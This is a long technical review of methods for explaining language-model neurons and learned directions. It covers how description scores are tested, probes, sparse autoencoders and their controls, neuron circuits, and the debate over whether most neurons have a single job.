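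Random text is an easy contrast because it usually has nothing in common with the passages that activate a neuron. For example, if a neuron fires only on Colorado, a judge given the description "places in the western United States" would correctly accept every passage about Colorado and reject nearly all random text, since few random passages mention the region. The judge would score close to 100% even though the description is wrong about Utah, Nevada and Wyoming. The test has to include passages about those states to reveal this mistake.

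Even a genuine accuracy of 95% would produce many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both firing and silent passages. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 firing passages and wrongly flag 49,950 silent ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. This matters to anyone using a description to find text that activates a neuron.

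The 73% is more impressive, because a description has to get individual tokens roughly right to achieve it. It is the share of the recoverable damage that a typical simulation restores. If at most 0.100 of the increase in loss from removing a neuron could be recovered, a typical simulation would recover 0.073. The figure covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues could describe more precisely than weak ones.

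Differences between the two experiments may explain the apparent conflict with Paulo and Belrose's result. Tigges and colleagues measured the damage from removing a single neuron, while Paulo and Belrose simulated tens of thousands of latents at once, so small error rates added up. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions, and the models that used them, were also nearly two years newer. A direct comparison would simulate more and more neurons in one layer of Qwen and track how the recovered share changes. If the share falls quickly, the descriptions are good enough for studying neurons one by one but not for rebuilding a layer.

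The written texts show that the descriptions identify something that really does drive the neurons, though not that they cover every trigger.

### Testing the scores

A score measures the quality of a description only if it falls when the description gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns this idea into two sanity checks. It illustrates the idea with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on pets. The table gives precision, recall and IoU, which is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the description applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

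| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right answer.

The two checks apply the same reasoning to real data, starting from labels that record which inputs contain a concept. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many false positives as there were positives to imitate one that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 measures on vision and language models and counted how often each measure's score fell.

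Only five metrics passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. If a concept appears in one input in 10,000, deleting half its labels changes plain accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points.

Correlation passed the extra labels test when the inputs were a random sample, but failed when half of them were top-activating examples. Bills and colleagues and many of their successors use such a mixture because the neuron would rarely fire in a small random sample. Choi and colleagues, for instance, scored descriptions on 20 top passages and five random ones. Suppose a description wrongly matches 4% of ordinary passages. There is an 82% chance that five random passages would include none of these, so the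 test would usually miss the problem. But if the neuron fires in only 20 of 10,000 passages, the description would produce about 400 false alarms, and its precision would be around 5%. Token-by-token scoring helps somewhat, because the top passages also contain many tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure matched neurons to their known functions, such as those of neurons in the last layer of a classifier. A perfect measure would score 1 and random guessing about 0. The highest score was 0.88, for correlation on a random sample. Correlation scored only 0.66 on the mixture of random and top examples.

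The same problem affects detection. With equal numbers of firing and random passages, its accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups. This measure, which Oikarinen and colleagues call balanced accuracy, failed the extra labels test. Testing a description on new text written from it has the opposite weakness, because it favours descriptions that are too narrow.

These checks help explain an earlier finding. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the highest-confidence descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues' pipeline. They tested whether each neuron fired on all text that referred to the described concept, and on no other text. Even these descriptions had high error rates. When they intervened on the neurons, they found little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions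 implied.

Passing the two checks doesn't make a particular score good. In the worked example, the description "doctors" got a correlation of 0.76, and a reader would have to know that a better description gets 0.985 to see that "doctors" left something out.

Méloux and colleagues suggest comparing results with those from an untrained network, a partly trained version of the model, or a version with only some layers randomised. In their experiments with classifiers trained on a network's activations, comparison with a randomised network eliminated some false discoveries and made the effects substantially smaller.

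A neuron with random weights still fires on some tokens more than others, and a description of those tokens may be accurate. If descriptions of such neurons score highly, a high score is weak evidence that a neuron has learned anything, even when the description is accurate.

Méloux and colleagues also warn that several incompatible explanations may fit the data equally well. Testing on more text of the same kind won't show which is right, so the test has to include cases where their predictions differ.

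### Accepting or rejecting a description

The following procedure combines these tests. It treats each pole as a separate unit.

1. Divide the text into three parts before starting. Write candidate descriptions from one part, choose among them with another, and keep the last for a single final test. Any experiments by an agent belong to the first part.
2. State the claim in full, including the range of activations and the kind of text it covers. "Fires above half of its maximum on English text about boats" is testable. "Boats" is not.
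3. Measure recall. Draw at least 50 firings at random from the claimed range, not just the top 20, and count how many fit the description. If 45 of 50 fit, the true share is probably between 79% and 96%.
4. Measure precision. Find passages that fit the description, without looking at the activations, and count how often the neuron fires. Include near misses, such as Utah for a Colorado neuron, to see where the description stops being true.
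5. Run the same tests with a description of another neuron from the same layer, and on a randomised copy of the model. The real description should do clearly better than the first control. If the randomised model scores just as well, the description may still predict firing, but it isn't evidence of a learned function.
6. If the description will be used to explain the model's behaviour, replace the neuron's activations with simulated ones and compare the loss with the loss after setting them to zero. A description that does no better than zero may still be useful for finding text, but it can't account for what the neuron contributes.

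If the firings that the description misses have something in common, researchers can add a second description and test the two together. If there are many false alarms, they can narrow the description and repeat the test on fresh text. They should accept the description once recall and precision are both high enough for its intended use, and publish both numbers with it. If it still falls short after several rounds of revision, they should reject it and record the neuron as unexplained.

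## Explaining directions spread over many neurons

A neuron that fires on both doctors and boats has no single-topic description, but some combination of neurons in its layer may respond to doctors alone. Such a combination is a direction d, and its activation is the projection d · h of the layer's activations h. Researchers must choose a direction before they can describe it, which they do by training a probe on labelled text, adjusting a direction until it is easy to describe, or training a sparse autoencoder.

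### Probes

To find a direction for medical text, a researcher labels passages as medical or not, records the model's activations on them, and fits a logistic regression:

probability that the text is medical = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d · h + b)))

The fitted weights d are the direction. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses probes like this to find the directions in the residual stream that represent a token's first letter.

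With a probe, the researcher picks the description first and then looks for a direction that fits it. The description can still be wrong, because a probe trained to detect medical text might respond to long Latin words instead. A probe therefore needs the same tests of precision and recall as a neuron, preferably on text from a different source. A probe also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label.

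High accuracy doesn't show that the model learned the concept, either. In one set of classification tasks in *SAEBench*, probe accuracy was 94% on a trained model and 84% on a randomly initialised one. Most of the information needed for classification was already available from the input tokens.

### Adjusting a direction to suit its description

Leo Gao, a member of the OpenAI team that used GPT-4 to explain neurons, tried letting the direction and its description improve each other. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

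1. Start from a random direction.
2. Have the explainer describe it and the simulator predict its activations from the description.
3. Keep the predictions fixed and change the direction slightly, so that its real activations correlate better with them.
4. Write a new description and repeat.

The third step can use gradients because the correlation is a smooth function of d when the predictions are fixed. For a single description, a linear regression of the predictions on h would give the best d. The procedure therefore resembles training a probe on labels from a language model.

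In layer 10, the optimised directions had an average simulation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That average was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons the team had described. However, the procedure maximises the same score it is judged by, so the result shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe, but not that the model uses them. Repeated runs can also find the same few directions, so the method doesn't break the layer down into parts.

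### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole set of directions at once, without labels or descriptions. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, each latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector dᵢ of length 1, which is its direction:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

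Here fᵢ is the latent's activation, ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity so that only a few latents are active at a time. Without the fixed length, training could reduce the second penalty without making fewer latents active, by making the decoder vectors longer and the activations smaller. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

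Suppose a layer has two neurons, and both fire on doctors and on boats. "Doctor" produces the activations (2, 1) and "boat" produces (1, 2). An SAE can learn one direction for each, (0.89, 0.45) for doctors and (0.45, 0.89) for boats, with these encoders:

doctor latent = ReLU(1.49h₁ − 0.75h₂)

boat latent = ReLU(1.49h₂ − 0.75h₁)

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Doctor latent | Boat latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
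| A doctor | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0 |
| A boat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.24 |
| A doctor on a boat | 3 | 3 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Both neurons fire on every row, but each latent is active only when its own concept is present. For "doctor", 2.24 × (0.89, 0.45) reconstructs (2, 1). Using the two neurons as the directions would reconstruct the neuron activations equally well, but the latent activations would sum to 3 instead of 2.24. The activity penalty therefore favours the separated directions, even though training never uses the words "doctor" and "boat".

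The encoder and decoder vectors differ here. Neuron 2 contributes to the decoder's direction for doctors, but in the encoder it lowers the doctor latent's activation because it fires even more strongly on boats.

Real SAEs usually have more latents than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of that layer's activation vectors, and looked most closely at an SAE with 4,096 latents.

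### Applying the same searches and tests

Once the direction is fixed, it has one activation value per token, just like a neuron. Researchers can scan a corpus for the examples that activate it most, then mask or replace tokens in them. The LessWrong post *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions for GPT2 Small* replaced "red" with "crimson" in a text that activated a latent for "red". The latent still responded most to that token, though much more weakly, so it wasn't merely detecting the word "red".

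Cardoso and colleagues ran token search on hundreds of SAE latents and showed that it works there too. Explainers, simulators and judges need no changes. A standard SAE latent is never negative, so it has only one pole to describe, whereas a probe direction has two.

The output can also be read in the same way. If a direction has the entries d₁, d₂, … along the neuron axes, adding one unit of it to h adds

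d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + …

to the residual stream, where v₁, v₂, … are the neurons' output vectors. For the doctor latent, this is 0.89v₁ + 0.45v₂. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on DNA sequences and promoted tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". DNA made up only a tiny part of the text that activated the neuron most correlated with it.

### The first comparisons with neurons

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small transformer. They compared 150 latents per layer with random directions, the stream's own coordinates, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). GPT-4 described each latent or direction based on five pieces of text that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description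 to simulate its activations on five more such pieces and five random ones.

Latents scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and offered little improvement in the last layer. Their scores were modest even in layer 1, where the first five latents scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The residual stream's coordinates did no better than random directions, as one might expect without a privileged basis.

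That experiment didn't involve neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP layers, many latents were easier to explain than the neurons, but many others never became active. In one SAE with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to describe.

Bricken and colleagues made a more careful comparison with neurons. One of them rated units without knowing whether each was a neuron or a latent. The ratings covered 412 ranges of activation from 162 units, so a good fit at high activations couldn't hide a poor fit at lower ones. Each rating combined the annotator's confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the activations and the promoted tokens. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the annotator couldn't suggest any explanation.

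Claude then wrote descriptions and used them to predict activations, and its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, it used the descriptions to judge which tokens each unit promoted. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

This was strong evidence for latents in that model. But the model's MLP layer had only 512 neurons to represent everything it learned, so those neurons may be unusually hard to explain. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were active extremely rarely or never.

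### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most later comparisons use detection or fuzzing, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced. The early advantage of latents also appeared in *SAEBench*, where they scored consistently and significantly higher than MLP neurons and PCA directions on a detection test.

The gap depends partly on how the model was trained. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only a few neurons per layer can be active at once. A judge used descriptions of 100 of its neurons to predict which passages activated them, and averaged 86.6% accuracy. The average was 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for one of the same width. This shows that a model's own neurons can become much easier to describe without an SAE. Bricken and colleagues had tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by enforcing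 sparsity during training and concluded that it couldn't work. The newer result doesn't refute them, because the neuron was silent on half of the test passages, and a judge can do well on such a test with an imperfect description.

Small differences in these scores mean little. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of descriptions. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did, on all four measures and in both models. For simulation scores in Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

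Averages over many latents were fairly stable, but scores for individual latents weren't. On most of the measures, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. A list of the "most interpretable latents" might therefore be unreliable, though a large gap between the averages for neurons and latents could still hold.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a different flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The software highlighted about 1.9 tokens per passage when the latent was active and 3.6 when it wasn't. Given the number of highlighted tokens to expect in inactive passages, a rule that only counted highlighted tokens reached 96.9% balanced accuracy without using the description or the text. The language models used as judges reached 83.8%.

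The judges don't seem to have used this clue, because the one that Chen retested scored the same without it. Chen also doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong. But a score of 84% isn't evidence for a description if counting scores higher. In a cleaner test on ordinary stretches of text, a scoring model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given descriptions shuffled between latents. This is much better evidence that the descriptions contain information about the latents.

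Description scores also don't measure how many units it takes to account for the model's behaviour. By that measure, Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction ĥ doesn't match h exactly, and the descriptions of the SAE's latents don't cover the difference. Researchers measure how much this difference matters by replacing h with ĥ and running the rest of the model. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

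A common way to express the damage is

loss recovered = (loss with h set to zero − loss with ĥ) / (loss with h set to zero − original loss)

Using the reconstruction from Bricken and colleagues' main SAE avoided 79% of the increase in loss caused by removing the MLP layer. For example, if removing the layer raised the loss from 3.00 to 4.00, using the reconstruction would raise it to 3.21.

They reply that a larger SAE with a weaker activity penalty leaves out less. One with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5% of the loss. They also switched off individual latents and found that the model's predictions changed in the ways the descriptions implied, so the recovered part is real. But they warn that the percentages may mislead, because recovering the last few per cent could require a very large number of rare latents.

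In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated vectors with 100 coordinates from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active in each vector, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

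TopK found 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so SAEs can succeed at this task. But real concepts vary in frequency, and an SAE is likely to miss a rare behaviour even if its reconstruction looks good.

Researchers who change one latent often add h − ĥ back afterwards to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The part of h that the latents don't describe therefore still affects the output.

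### Latents that depend on the run and the size

Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, in an SAE with 512 latents. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded most to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

The activity penalty encourages such splitting. In the two-neuron example, "a doctor on a boat" activates two latents, with a total activation of 4.47. A third latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) could reconstruct the same vector alone, with an activation of 4.24. If the SAE has spare latents and such text is common enough, training will tend to add this one. It lowers the penalty whether or not the model itself represents doctors on boats as a separate concept.

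The same pressure can stop a latent from activating on some inputs that fit its pattern. *SAEBench* describes a latent for words that start with S that doesn't activate on an arbitrary 5% of them, because more specific latents already cover those words. Researchers call this absorption. "Starts with S" would then have perfect precision, but its recall would be below 1, and a reader could not guess why.

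Training again with a different random seed also changes the latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two SAEs can function alike without sharing reproducible latents. In related early work, Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as they varied the activity penalty, with no setting that stood out as the right one.

In defence of SAEs, Bricken and colleagues point to latents that do recur. Their DNA, Hebrew and base64 latents each had a counterpart in a separately trained model, with activations that correlated at 0.92 for DNA and Hebrew and 0.85 for base64. They conjecture that the true concepts come in tight clusters, and that a small SAE summarises each cluster while a larger one separates its members. If so, the three base64 latents are consistent with the single one because they divide the same cluster more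 finely.

This is a reasonable account of splitting, but it doesn't explain absorption or latents that appear in only one run. DNA and Hebrew are conspicuous kinds of text that almost any method should separate, so the matches for them show that some latents are robust, but not how many.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction at all. Suppose a model arranged the days of the week evenly around a circle. The projections onto the direction for Monday would be:

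| Day | Projection |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

This direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. Tilting it about 13 degrees towards Tuesday gives all seven days different values, but puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. No single direction can reproduce the circle, on which every day is equally far from the next. An SAE could use seven latents, one per day, and each might get an excellent description. But none of the descriptions would include the order of the days, which the circle represents.

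Defenders can reply that apparent exceptions sometimes turn out to be directions. Bricken and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found concepts that didn't seem to be represented as directions, but Neel Nanda then defined the concepts differently and found that they were. Bricken and colleagues also acknowledge that some latents may be better understood as a family that varies along two dimensions, such as latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Grouping latents whose directions are close together, and plotting h within the space they span, can reveal structure that describing each latent separately would miss.

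*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that scoring a latent by its description assumes the latent's meaning fits into a few words. The paper therefore proposes two ways to score latents without a description.

### Latents from models that never learned anything

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. They described 100 latents from each SAE and tested the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Detection gave similar results. The scores differed more in small models.

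In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. The scores fell to near chance, which helps to explain the result. In the randomised models, each token still had the same embedding everywhere, so an SAE could find latents that were active on one particular token. "The word *boat*" accurately describes such a latent, even though the network has learned nothing about boats.

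To measure this, they computed the share pₜ of a latent's activation that fell on each distinct token t in its top examples, and then the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy H is 0 if all the activation is on one token and about 3.0 if it is spread evenly over 20 tokens. In the trained model, H rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later latents represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low.

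So the latents did differ, but the usual scores didn't show the difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models. When Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they got many latents for single tokens and couldn't make much sense of the others. *SAEBench* repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B and found that latents from the trained model scored only slightly higher on detection but were significantly better for classifying text.

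These replies are a better defence of SAEs than of the scores. Neurons in a randomised model could pose the same problem, so the finding isn't a reason to prefer neurons to SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but restricted the SAE. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This SAE's latents scored 0.88 on detection, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also did about as well as the ordinary SAE when used to edit facts in the model's output.

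This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to a random one can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the model Korznikov and colleagues used, vectors have 2,304 dimensions and two random ones typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still change these directions substantially. Training could also change the encoders freely, and the encoder determines when a latent is active. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder vectors at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Training the encoder clearly matters for these scores, even if the decoder can stay close to its starting values.

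### Controls for a direction

The tests of wording from the previous section still apply, but someone describing a direction also has to justify choosing it. The most basic control is to run the same pipeline on the same text for the layer's neurons and for random directions. For an SAE, the controls should also include an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model and one with a frozen random encoder. If the latents don't clearly outscore these controls, the scores aren't evidence that the SAE found anything the model had learned. A table of a latent's average activation on each token is another useful baseline. If the table predicts the latent's activations as well as the description does, the latent is probably a token detector, even if the description suggests something more complex.

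The test also needs checking. Shuffling the descriptions between latents should reduce the score to chance, and simple rules that ignore the description, such as counting highlighted tokens, should do worse than the judge. Repeating the test with newly sampled passages shows whether a latent's score is stable enough to single out that latent.

To find out whether a latent depends on the training run, one can train a second SAE with a different seed and a third of a different size, then check whether either contains a latent whose activations correlate with the original latent's. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each SAE, so this is practical for a small model. If a latent has no counterpart, its description may still be accurate, but the latent shouldn't be presented as one of the model's own concepts without evidence from interventions.

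The average reconstruction error isn't enough to support a claim about a specific behaviour, so the researcher should also replace h with ĥ on the relevant prompts and check that the behaviour persists. If it disappears, the SAE has left out something the behaviour depends on. If it persists, zeroing the latent should change the behaviour as the latent's description predicts, and by more than zeroing a random latent with similar activation.

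A probe needs fewer controls. Training it on shuffled labels shows how well it can do by memorising, and training it on a randomised model's activations shows how well it can do from the tokens alone. Testing it on text from another source can reveal that it learned some other property of the labelled examples instead of the intended one.

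## Choosing between a single neuron and a learned direction

A neuron is already part of the model, so anyone with the weights can study it. Finding a learned direction takes labels or a training run, plus controls to show that it isn't an artifact of the training. This work is worthwhile if single neurons respond to too many different things to be explained, or if a concept is spread across too many of them. For several years, most researchers assumed that both were true of language models, but several studies from 2026 dispute this.

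### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons it takes to recognise a feature of a text. They used k-sparse probes, logistic regressions that use at most k neurons from a layer. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron tracks the feature. Trying every set of k neurons is rarely feasible, so one of their methods starts with a larger set, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, refits the probe, and repeats until k are left. They probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

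Compound words gave the messiest results. A model receives "social security" as two tokens and must combine them to represent the phrase. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that fired on the phrase but not on either word without the other. In a larger sample of text, however, these neurons also fired on a very wide variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at its top-activating examples would have missed this, because 16 of the top 20 in a corpus of 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

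A model can still identify a phrase by adding up the activations of several neurons that each respond to more than one phrase. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 4 on "social security" and 6 on a different phrase that doesn't activate the other two. No single neuron can pick out "social security", because each responds more strongly to another phrase. But the three activations sum to 12 for "social security" and only 6 for each of the other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Sharing neurons in this way suits phrases well because only one two-word phrase can end at any token.

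Features of a whole passage, such as its language, gave much cleaner results. One neuron in the middle layers fired on "return" only in code written in Go. Setting the smallest model's French neuron to zero raised its loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues warned that even a very high probe score doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one feature. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1-score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to affect the score.

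Composition is also easy to mistake for superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. If a model also has a neuron for football, it could represent "living female footballer" by combining the three. A one-neuron probe would do badly and a three-neuron probe well, as with "social security", even though each neuron represents only one feature. It therefore helps to check what else each neuron responds to before concluding that a concept needs a learned direction.

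### Circuits as small as those from an autoencoder

Arora and colleagues asked how many units it takes to account for a behaviour, and whether it takes fewer SAE latents than neurons. Their main task was choosing between singular and plural verbs. Each example pairs a sentence opening such as "The parents" with a counterpart, "The parent", and the score m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They used 300 pairs per task to rank the units in Llama 3.1 8B by estimated effect on m, kept the top k as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They removed a unit by setting it to its average activation.

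faithfulness = (m with only the circuit left − m with every unit removed) / (m of the full model − m with every unit removed)

Completeness has the same formula, except that the first term is m with only the circuit removed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit removed. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the model without it gives 0.2, the faithfulness is 0.95 and the completeness is 0.05.

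Earlier studies compared SAEs with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which made neurons look worse than they are. When a neuron fires, it adds its output vector to the layer's output, changing almost all of the 4,096 coordinates. A circuit may therefore need thousands of output coordinates to represent what a single neuron can. Using neuron activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits.

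A better way of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by an average gradient of m, which Arora and colleagues computed from ten backward passes. Their alternative, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It freezes parts of the model's nonlinear operations at their values for the current sentence, so the model is approximately linear when computing gradients.

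RelP also halves the gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Suppose the two factors of a gated neuron are 3 and −2, so its activation is −6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives −6, for a total of −12. Halving the gradients credits each factor with −3, so the total equals the activation.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons were as sparse as SAE latents. The final tests used the original model, so the approximations can't have inflated these scores. The comparison may even have favoured the SAEs, because a circuit could include the SAE's entire reconstruction error as a single unit.

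The result is strong evidence that circuits can be small without SAEs. But it doesn't show that the 200 neurons are as easy to describe as the latents. Verb agreement is also a simple task, and the test sentences followed fixed templates.

The state capitals task was closer to reasoning. For the question about Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. For most of the dataset's 50 questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

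These interventions show that the chosen neurons matter. However, Arora and colleagues chose them partly because their descriptions made sense, so readers can infer little about the other 234 neurons from the neat diagram. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Do most neurons have one job?

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters.

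The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. Since weaker activations mostly add related topics, a lower threshold would mainly move neurons from "one job" to "two related jobs". The percentages also depend on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Such choices can change the results a lot. In GPT-2 XL, one neuron in 300 had a high-scoring description, but about 1.7% counted as interpretable by the most generous measure Cammarata and colleagues used at OpenAI.

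Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its concept during training. One neuron started by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron can combine almost any concepts that rarely occur together. If a neuron's triggers all derive from one concept, a short description can probably cover them, and an SAE would split up triggers that belong together. If the triggers are unrelated, researchers have to separate the neuron into directions before they can explain it.

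Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from image models. In the original Inception V1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, but not to the model's size or training data, 99–100% were. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. Smaller versions of the improved network had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for specific kinds, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

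Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, considers the work on supposedly polysemantic neurons an important contribution and finds the idea of gradual extension useful. But he doubts that experiments on very small layers, some with only 10 neurons, can rule out superposition in large models. Superposition requires many directions that barely overlap. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.32 in 10 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000, so superposition would help a network with 10 neurons much less. The math seems right to me, so the absence of superposition in a tiny layer is weak evidence that a language model lacks it.

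Heimersheim also argues that language models seem to perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, and that clean neurons alone could not do this. Combining neurons partly answers this argument, because it lets a model distinguish far more things than it has neurons. Twenty clean neurons, taken three at a time, give 1,140 combinations. But the model must also produce the right output for each combination, and it isn't clear that clean neurons are enough for that. Heimersheim made his argument before Tigges and colleagues published their paper, and was open to changing his mind.

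Others were more dismissive. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

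Cammarata intends the 90% figure as a rough estimate, and it may not hold for older models. Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons are hard to explain as offshoots of one concept, but they come from small, ungated models. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let a model store more features without losing sparsity.

### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on its weak activations. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would become about 2.06, and the probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average.

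They then examined what the remaining strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components drove its activation in a given passage and which later components used its output. They clustered these small circuits into "modes", so two passages about different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with a much larger causal effect than the others.

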